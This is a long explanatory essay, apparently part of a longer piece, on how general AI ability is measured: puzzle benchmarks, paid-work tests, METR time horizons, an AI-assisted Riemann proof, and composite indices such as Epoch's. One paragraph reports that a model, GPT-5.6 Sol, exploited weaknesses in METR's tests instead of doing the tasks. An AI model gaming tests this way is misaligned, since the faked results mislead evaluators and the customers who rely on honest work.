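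As with the cognitive batteries, a low score is more informative than a high one. When ARC Prize published its human results, models were still far behind, and it wrote: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." It was reasonable to treat the gap as evidence that AGI had not arrived, and one can consistently do so without treating the closing of the gap as proof that it has.

ARC Prize introduces a harder benchmark each time models catch up, so critics could fairly ask whether any result would satisfy it. ARC Prize describes the series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and AGI, which suggests that the series should end when nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas. Such tasks will be harder to keep easy for people, and if most people fail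 them too, an AI's failure will no longer show that it falls short of ordinary human ability.

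## Paid work, long tasks and scientific discoveries

A tester can give a system the work that people already do for money instead of inventing new puzzles. Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford University, proposed this in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005) as a replacement for the Turing test. To pass his employment test, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Progress towards human-level AI is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. OpenAI's charter sets a similar test, but machines must outperform people, and they must do so for most economically valuable work, not all of it.

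Nilsson's fraction depends on whether it counts tasks or whole jobs. If machines could do nine tenths of the tasks in every occupation, but the last tenth always needed a person, they could do 90% of tasks but 0% of jobs. A high fraction also wouldn't show that anyone had built the general system Nilsson wanted, which people could teach any of thousands of jobs, because thousands of specialised programs could reach the same fraction.

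Employment statistics are a poor substitute for such a count. Laws, prices and distrust can keep people in jobs that machines do well, and machines can replace workers without being intelligent, as automatic lifts did with lift operators. Researchers therefore test machines on samples of paid work.

### Office tasks and freelance projects

OpenAI published GDPval in 2025 to test AI models on office work, using 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task is a request, often with files attached, for a product such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. An expert from the same occupation compares the model's product with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie.

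In the original study, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons and GPT-5 38.8%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model that is only equal to the professionals can score above 50%. If each side won 40% of comparisons and the other 20% were ties, each would score 60%.

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, uses whole freelance projects instead. Its 240 projects include architectural drawings, animated videos, video games and data analysis. The professionals who originally did them took a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5. Evaluators compare the machine's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The best system at launch, the agent Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects,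 and GPT-5 on 1.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 later raised the record to 3.75%.

GPT-5 therefore matched or beat professionals on 39% of one set of tasks and 2% of another. The size of the tasks probably explains more of this difference than the standard of acceptance does. The standard explains little, because both studies compare the AI's work with a professional's. If a project had four parts and GPT-5 had an independent 38.8% chance of doing each part well enough, it would complete 2.3% of projects (0.388⁴).

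The kind of work differs too. Most GDPval tasks involve producing documents, and the material needed is provided. Many freelance projects require a system to operate design software and to notice by eye or ear that something is wrong. Results from stronger models could help separate the two explanations. If only the number of parts mattered, a model that scored 83% on each of four parts would complete 47% of projects. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus guessed that Claude Mythos, a stronger model from the spring of 2026, would complete under 20% and perhaps under 10%. If he was right, the kind of work matters a lot.

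The freelance projects are more informative than GDPval for judging whether a system has reached AGI under OpenAI's charter, because a customer pays for the finished work. They were much less useful for ranking the models of 2025, because Manus completed about six projects and GPT-5 about four, so two lucky results could have reversed their order. GDPval separates models better, at least until most of them win or tie nearly every comparison with human professionals.

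### Measuring ability by the length of a task

METR, the testing organisation where Rein works, puts easy and hard tasks on a single scale. It pays programmers to do a set of mostly software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that METR expects it to complete half the time. The model may work much faster than people, so a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean it can work alone for eight hours.

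To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log₂(h/t))).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and s is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the probability is 50%. Doubling the task's length lowers the natural logarithm of the odds of success (the logit) by s. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is h / 2^(1.39/s).

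Suppose model A has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a steepness of 0.5, while model B has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a steepness of 1. Although A's 50% horizon is twice as long as B's, its 80% horizon is shorter, at about 1.2 hours compared with about 1.5 hours for B.

| Time a person needs | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 88% |
| 2 hours | 73% | 73% |
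| 8 hours | 50% | 27% |
| 16 hours | 38% | 12% |

The curves cross at two hours. An employer with many short tasks should choose B, and one with long projects and somebody to check the results should choose A. A ranking by time horizon depends on the success rate that the tester chooses, so one time horizon per model isn't enough to compare their general ability.

### When models outgrow the tasks

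*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 50% horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The early gains in this three-year trend are far too large to be noise, but the latest values are much less certain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because METR needs tasks that a model can't do to set an upper limit on its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which take people about 30 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20.

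Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks off work to do it. He also points out that long tasks in real workplaces often have changing goals, involve other people and produce results that colleagues disagree about how to judge. Automatically scored tests leave most of this out.

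Cheating had an even larger effect on METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In some runs, the model exploited a weakness in the test instead of doing the task as intended. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted these runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The last figure is about nine times the length of the longest tasks, so it depends almost entirely on extending the curve beyond the data.

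The lowest figure is the best guide for a customer who wants honest work, because a faked result is useless to her. But it may understate Sol's ability, since Sol might have been able to do the tasks it cheated on properly. Leaving out the cheating runs assumes that Sol would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is probably too generous if it cheated mostly when it was stuck. The choice also affects rankings, since Sol is roughly level with Opus 4.6 if cheating counts as failure and far ahead if it doesn't.

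### Objections to the time horizon

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. METR's original study rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as changing conditions and costly mistakes. No model in that study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin also estimates that about a third of the main group of tasks had public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

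He is even more critical of METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people. METR based each estimate on about three successful attempts, mostly by people its staff knew. It paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work, but it also offered bonuses for speed. On a task that takes four hours on average, a programmer on $75 an hour would earn another $75 by working an extra hour, but could lose the $300 bonus for the fastest success. The bonuses therefore weakened the incentive to work slowly, except for people with no chance of being fastest.

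If everyone timed on the tasks took twice as long as a typical programmer, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the order of the models and the time it takes for horizons to double would stay the same. This objection therefore weakens a claim that a model can do a day's work much more than a claim that one model is better than another. Public solutions are a problem for both claims, because some models may have memorised more of them than others.

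METR acknowledged in its original paper that the tasks were cleaner than real work. It reported that models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. That supports the trend over time, but it doesn't justify reading the horizon as the length of job that a model can take over from an employee.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, objects that a 50% success rate is too low for work that has to be reliable, and that the graph covers software rather than general intelligence. He would like to see results at 95% or 99%. At 95%, the horizons of models A and B above would shrink to about 8 and 31 minutes. METR also reports an 80% horizon, but it prefers 50% because the choice of tasks affects that estimate least. It would need a very large set of tasks with almost no faulty ones to estimate a 99% horizon, since even a few faulty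 tasks could determine the result.

This is a good statistical reason for reporting the 50% horizon, but it doesn't settle an employer's question about reliability. How much reliability she needs depends on how long it takes to check the work. A system that succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks saves her a lot of work if she can test a program in five minutes, but very little if checking takes as long as writing the program.

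In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that includes cost, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an AI system and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The AI system achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which was based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed had taken people about 16 hours, including time spent on ideas that failed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then let several AI models spend up to $10,000 per run on improving an already fast version. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and the trial left out newer models and people working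 with AI. The measure counts partial progress, unlike a pass-or-fail test, but so far it covers only one kind of research.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Unsolved scientific problems avoid one weakness of all these tests. Nobody has the answer, so it cannot be in a model's training data.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of 1/2. The function is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, and if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to any point stays very close to a known estimate.

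Alpöge published a four-page note rather than a conventional paper, along with about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relates the checks that followed to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier.

| Question | What the checks found |
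|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the famous problem? | Two independent tools matched it to the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics |
| Does the code compile? | Yes, all 175,187 modules do |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | Yes, using only Lean's standard axioms |
| Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean? | Several independently written checkers also accepted it |

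The first question matters because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that this statement is the one Riemann made. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described Mathlib's version of the statement more than a year before the proof, so Alpöge and Claude could not have changed it to fit what they could prove.

A bug in the software is also unlikely. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. On 21 November, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof as correct. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, noted that some additional checks were still running the next day, including a repeat with Lean's own kernel, the small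 program that verifies each step. None of the completed checks had found an error. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors either, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

The code also proves the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to zeta, but not for wider classes of functions. A shorter version of about 76,000 lines has since passed several independent checks. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) credits it to Luke Sernau and collaborators, while Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, says Anthropic used Claude to produce it.

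The proof has not yet been peer reviewed or fully explained. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at about 60,000 pages. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a solution, still lists the problem as open. To award the prize, it requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. An unmet prize requirement is not evidence that the proof is wrong.

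### What the proof shows about general ability

Mathematicians and forecasters had expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved for much longer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the forecasting site Metaculus still predicted a solution around 2035 just before the announcement. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who argued that people could have dismissed earlier AI proofs by saying that the problems, though famous, happened to be easy for machines. This proof is harder to dismiss that way, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI.

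Naming the problem in advance prevents a company from choosing an impressive result afterwards, but it doesn't show how often a model succeeds. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis and had found a related result instead. Readers can't calculate a success rate from a list of discoveries, as they can from benchmark results, unless the company also publishes everything its models tried and failed to prove.

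Torres reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said after a first look that the proof used much of the Langlands program, a large network of conjectures and theorems connecting number theory with other fields. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*) that, at first glance, the proof's approach looked completely different from that of an earlier AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. So Claude and Alpöge did more than search through small variations on a known argument. But all of this is mathematics, where a model can use Lean to check immediately whether a step is valid.

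Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Models might solve the hardest problems in those subjects and still struggle to plan a wedding. An early example from physics is a theory of quantum gravity that a physicist at Stanford University and OpenAI developed with GPT-6 Astra and posted five days after the Riemann announcement. VentureBeat describes the theory as unverified and contested. Physicists have no equivalent of Lean for checking whether such a theory is true of the world, so even a correct one would take much longer to confirm than a mathematical proof.

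Proving the Riemann hypothesis would show that an AI has extraordinary ability in one area, but it would be little evidence of ability in others. An AI could also match an ordinary person at every cognitive task without being able to prove the hypothesis, since no ordinary person can.

Discoveries are also poor evidence for ranking models. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that the announcement didn't say which version of Claude Alpöge had used. Different models also rarely work on the same problem with the same time, money and human help. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of another long-standing conjecture, that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different. Both companies' models had apparently reached the same result, and a lead of a few hours would be very weak evidence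 that one was more intelligent.

### Who deserves the credit

Alpöge gave Claude much of the credit. He wrote that he chose to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and found the right way to apply them to the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". The method builds on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov that proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. One step of that argument has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. According to the note, the method replaces that step with a long chain of transformations, and Claude suggested the length. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

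Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. In a press report reposted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, he compared the two to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Alpöge has far more mathematical training than most users, including a doctorate from Princeton. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, he said after his first degree that solving this problem was his dream.

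This is the same difficulty as with a harness, except that part of the system is now a person. The proof shows that Alpöge and Claude together could solve the problem in about six weeks, but not what Claude would have done with a weaker mathematician or without one. Claude's failure in August might suggest the guidance was essential, but the model may also have improved by November, and OpenAI had published related results in between.

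Other results show that models can sometimes succeed without such guidance. Torres summarises a report that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. A controlled comparison could test this further by giving several open problems to a model alone, to experts alone, and to experts with the model. It could no longer include the Riemann hypothesis, because later models will have seen the proof in training.

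Choosing the problem is also part of research. The mathematician Shing-Tung Yau, quoted in HK01's *黎曼猜想迎突破 丘成桐稱震動全世界*, said that machines are much better at solving problems than at posing important ones. In this case, Riemann had posed the problem 167 years earlier, and generations of mathematicians had established its importance.

### Superintelligence that cannot drive

Elon Musk responded to the proof by saying that superintelligence had arrived. Superintelligence usually means an AI far better than people at almost everything, so this is a stronger claim than AGI. Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that there was still no level-5 self-driving car, one that can drive anywhere a person could. NDTV (2026) reports that he also said most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, and that no robot comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without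 training.

The best reply to Musk is that an extraordinary result in one field doesn't establish superiority in others. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but a task much easier than driving would have been enough to show that it was not generally intelligent. Claude's abilities are far broader than Deep Blue's, but the proof is evidence only of its ability in mathematics, and an expert helped to produce it.

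The best reply to LeCun is that his examples depend on more than intelligence. Driving requires sensors, fast reactions and a very low rate of fatal errors, and robots need good hands as well as good judgement. Many definitions of AGI, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, leave out physical skill. One person who replied to LeCun pointed out that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers, even if they don't meet the level 5 definition. These cars also run on different software from Claude, so their limits are weak evidence of what Claude can do.

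LeCun's point about practice is harder to answer, even if a 17-year-old's training is counted as 17 years rather than 20 hours, as another reply suggested. Those years contain only about 100,000 waking hours, while LeCun says that developers have billions of hours of driving data. On his figures, a machine has at least 10,000 times as much experience available and still drives in fewer places than a teenager can. This is a weakness under Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency, but it doesn't matter under a definition based only on performance in mental work.

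### Rediscovering general relativity

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of discovery that would require a system to find new concepts rather than prove a given statement. He suggested training a system with a knowledge cutoff of, say, 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

The cutoff prevents contamination while still letting the testers know the right answer. It is also fair to the system, because important clues existed by 1911. Einstein had already argued that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit deviated slightly from Newton's predictions. Testers would have to fix their instructions in advance, though, since a physicist who knows general relativity could easily guide the system towards it with well-chosen questions.

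A success would be much stronger evidence of originality than a high score on existing questions, although only in one field, mathematical physics. A failure would be hard to interpret. Almost no physicist of 1911 could have produced the theory, so failing wouldn't show that a system falls short of ordinary human ability. The system might also fail because far less text survives from before 1911 than companies use to train current models.

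Nobody can give this test to Astra or Claude, because their training data already includes general relativity. Somebody would have to train a new model on the old texts, so the result would be evidence more about the training method than about any model available today.

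## One ability score from many benchmarks

A mathematical proof, a set of puzzle games and a time horizon for software tasks each cover only part of what people mean by intelligence. Several organisations therefore combine many benchmarks into a single number for each model. This number is meaningful only if the benchmarks measure something in common, and they seem to, because a model that does well on one usually does well on the others.

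### The general factor

The general factor in theories of human abilities is based on the same pattern in people's test results. It is a latent ability, which researchers cannot observe directly but estimate from the pattern of scores on many tests. A test's loading is the correlation between its scores and the factor. The square of the loading is the share of the variation in scores that the factor accounts for. If two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 and share nothing except the factor, the correlation between them is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

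By 2023 there were enough capable language models to apply this method to them. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), an early paper by Burnell and others, compared 29 models. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Burnell and his co-authors described the results with three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

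*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) compared 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor. Its average loading was 0.81, so it accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. Another factor covered the tests of knowledge, reading and writing.

More recent studies attribute even more of the variation to one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also found almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge, although some of its correlations may be based on as few as five models. Each study used different models and tests,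 so the higher percentages don't show that models are becoming more alike.

There is also evidence of a second factor that distinguishes companies' models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis by Greg Burnham at the research organisation Epoch AI. Two components explained most of the variation in his data. One was roughly general capability, and he called the other "Claudiness" because models in Anthropic's Claude family were often strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

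### Whether the factor is only a measure of size

Suppose a researcher tests children aged 4 to 16 on vocabulary, arithmetic and long jump. The scores would correlate strongly, because older children do better on all three tests. A factor analysis would find a general factor, but that factor would mostly reflect age. Among children born in the same month, the correlation between vocabulary and long jump might almost disappear.

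Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, may raise language models' scores on many tests at once, as age does for children. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. Ho and colleagues found that estimated ability rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute. Their central estimate is that ten times the compute raises ability by more than a third of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Shared training data could have a similar effect. If companies train on much of the same text, a model that learns more from it will improve on many tests at once.

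Compute can't explain all of the improvement. Ho and colleagues estimate that better training methods alone would raise the ability of the best models by about 0.3 units a year, though they consider this estimate very uncertain. For comparison, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05 units.

The reason a model does better on most tests hardly matters for ranking it against others, but it matters more for a claim that the model has reached AGI. If the factor reflects how much relevant material a model has absorbed, a high score may not predict performance on tasks for which no such material exists. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor represents intelligence or achievement, in the sense of what a student has learned at school.

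A general factor that explains most of the variance in scores across all models can explain little of it among the best few. Suppose general ability has a standard deviation of 15 points across all models, and each test adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 5. The factor then accounts for 15²/(15² + 5²), or 90%, of the variance in scores. Among the leading models, ability might have a standard deviation of only 3 points. The factor would then account for 3²/(3² + 5²), or about 26%, and most of the variance among those models would be specific to the test.

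### How Epoch's index works

Factor analysis works best when every model has a score on every benchmark, but old and new models rarely have scores on the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues solve this problem with a method similar to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who answered different questions. Epoch AI uses their method to produce the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI).

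The method gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score rises with ability. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 160 has an exponent of −1 and an expected score of 73%. A model with an ability of 155 has an expected score of 62%. The two models' expected scores would be much closer on a very easy or very hard benchmark.

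| Difficulty of the benchmark (slope 0.1) | Ability 155 | Ability 160 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 0.2 |
| 150 | 62% | 73% | 11 |
| 200 | 1.1% | 1.8% | 0.7 |

Under this method, a saturated benchmark has almost no effect on the order of the leading models. When they all score above 99%, even large changes in ability barely change the expected score.

Two models' abilities can be compared even if the models never take the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and model C scores 50% on the first and 27% on the second. The second benchmark must then be 10 points harder on the ability scale. If model A scores 73% on the first benchmark, it is 10 points above C. If model B scores 50% on the second, it is also 10 points above C, so A and B have the same ability.

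A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, would leave the predictions unchanged. Someone therefore has to fix two points on the scale, like the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

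No score on this scale marks human ability, and the same is true of preference leaderboards. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that METR ties its measure to something people can interpret, the time a task takes a person, whereas Epoch doesn't. Epoch can therefore combine many kinds of benchmarks, but a score of 166 alone cannot show that a system has reached AGI.

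### What a single number discards

Suppose two invented models, P and Q, take two benchmarks, one for coding and one for vision, each with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. P scores 80% on coding and 50% on vision, and Q does the reverse. Each model gets an ability of about 156, for which the formula predicts 65% on both tests. All four predictions are wrong by 15 points, and somebody choosing a model for coding by ability alone would have no reason to prefer P, even though it scored 30 points higher than Q on the coding benchmark.

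If we add a second coding benchmark with the same difficulty, slope and model scores as the first, P's ability rises to about 158 and Q's falls to about 154. P now ranks higher, although neither model has changed. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence on the index.

Comparing predicted scores with actual ones revealed cases of specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires a model to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. These were exceptions. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained on average 81% of the variation. One number therefore summarises a large group of models well, but is much less reliable for comparing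 two particular models on a particular kind of work.

Two models can have the same total score but differ widely on individual tests. Astra and Sol tied on Artificial Analysis' index, and *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), also by Artificial Analysis, reports where they differed. On a test of knowledge, Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't know the right one, was 51%, compared with 92% for Sol. Astra also scored 6 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. But it was rated about 80 points lower than Sol on a version of GDPval, the test of office work, and scored two or three points lower on tests such as customer support and reasoning about long documents.

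### Astra against Claude Fable 5.1

OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Its closest rival was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in the same week. Whether Astra was the most intelligent depends on which index, and even which version of it, is used. The ECI figures below come from Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which Epoch published. The later Artificial Analysis figures come from *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report by TRT Haber.

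| Index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 166 | 164 |
| Epoch, software engineering only | 164 | 167 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 4.1.1 | 61 | 66 |
| The same index, version 4.2 | 55 | 57 |
| The same index, version 4.3 | 53 | 53 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67 | 70 |

Epoch and Artificial Analysis probably disagree mostly because they use different tests. Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index, so it benefits from any collection with a lot of mathematics. Fable did well on Artificial Analysis' tests of long office projects.

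The choice of tests also explains how Fable lost a five-point lead over Astra in about a week, although neither model changed. For version 4.2, Artificial Analysis added new tests and dropped GPQA Diamond, a saturated set of science questions. For version 4.3, it added Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models use a computer's command line, and a version of AutomationBench, the test of office workflows. Astra is better than Fable at both. The same changes turned Astra's tie with Sol into a lead of 53 to 47. The company made the changes for good reasons. Among other reasons, it wanted to raise the share of private tests from 20% to 45% so that models could not memorise the answers. But anyone who had cited the index as proof that Fable was more intelligent would have had to withdraw the claim a week later.

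Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* compared the two models using published results with similar test conditions. The higher-scoring model changed repeatedly from test to test.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific research tasks | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 95.0% | 90.0% |
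| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line coding | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| WebDev Arena | Votes on websites the models built | 1797 | 1762 |
| OSWorld 2 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | 72.9% |
| LiveBench | Mixed questions | 82.2 | 83.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Hard academic questions | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects lasting several weeks | 1562 | 1662 |

Astra leads on five tests and Fable on four, so neither dominates the other. Grouping the tests by subject doesn't give a clear ranking either. Fable leads on both coding indices, but Astra leads on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and in votes on websites.

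Some of these differences are too small to mean anything. If OSWorld 2 had 300 independent tasks, each score would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.3 points. A two-point lead on Epoch's index is also small. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.1, it corresponds to expected scores of 52.5% and 47.5%.

Differences in harness add to the uncertainty from sampling error. Epoch takes some scores from outside sources that tested models with different harnesses, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed how much the harness alone can change a score. The index also doesn't account for cost. The two models tied at 53 points, but at that level Astra cost an average of $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63, according to TRT Haber. That difference would give a customer with a fixed budget a clear reason to choose Astra.

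The available evidence therefore doesn't establish which model is more intelligent in general, though it supports narrower claims, for example that Astra is better at automating office workflows and Fable is better at long projects with thousands of files.

Both companies have since released newer versions. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' index with 65, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Fable 5.1 had scored 66 in early September, but the index changed in between, so comparing the two scores does not show whether Fable improved.

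*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two models led the Epoch index. Epoch then gave them and four other models real tasks from its own work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Leaked, faulty and familiar tasks

Faults in the benchmarks carry over to the index. Some random errors cancel out in the fitting, because a model that is lucky on one test is usually unlucky on another. But the fitting cannot correct an error that pushes many scores in the same direction. If a company's models were trained on the questions from most public benchmarks, this contamination will make them look more capable on the index than they are.

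An unusually good result on one benchmark can be a sign of contamination, but it doesn't prove it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its other results predicted. A model might do that because it had seen the tasks in training or because its developer had made it good at coding. Testing it on new, similar tasks would help to separate these explanations, since a model that had memorised the old tasks would do worse on the new ones.

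SWE-bench Verified also had faulty tasks. It consists of 500 software problems from real projects, and automatic tests decide whether a solution is correct. OpenAI introduced the benchmark in 2024 and audited it in February 2026. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. They also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the official solution has an advantage over one that works out its own, because a faulty test may reject a correct solution that differs from the official one.

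OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and Epoch rated it "flawed" in September 2026. Mowshowitz noted in November that Epoch's reviews had found severe issues in several common benchmarks.

Training a model on the type of task in a benchmark distorts comparisons even when no questions have leaked. An equally capable model with less practice in that format will score lower, so the benchmark partly measures preparation.

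### Giving every model the same practice

Guanhua Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy called train-before-test. They give every model the same additional training on examples of the task before testing it, so that models already trained on similar examples lose their advantage.

Suppose model X scores 70% and model Y 60%, and that after identical practice X scores 74% and Y 80%. X gained little because it had already practised, and Y then ranks higher. The first scores measure how well each model does now, while the second measure how well it could do after preparation.

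*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that related benchmarks often ranked models in very different orders, and that the rankings agreed much more closely after the extra training. The paper also introduces a variant that needs no prepared training examples. This variant similarly improved agreement between GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics word problems that had ranked the models differently.

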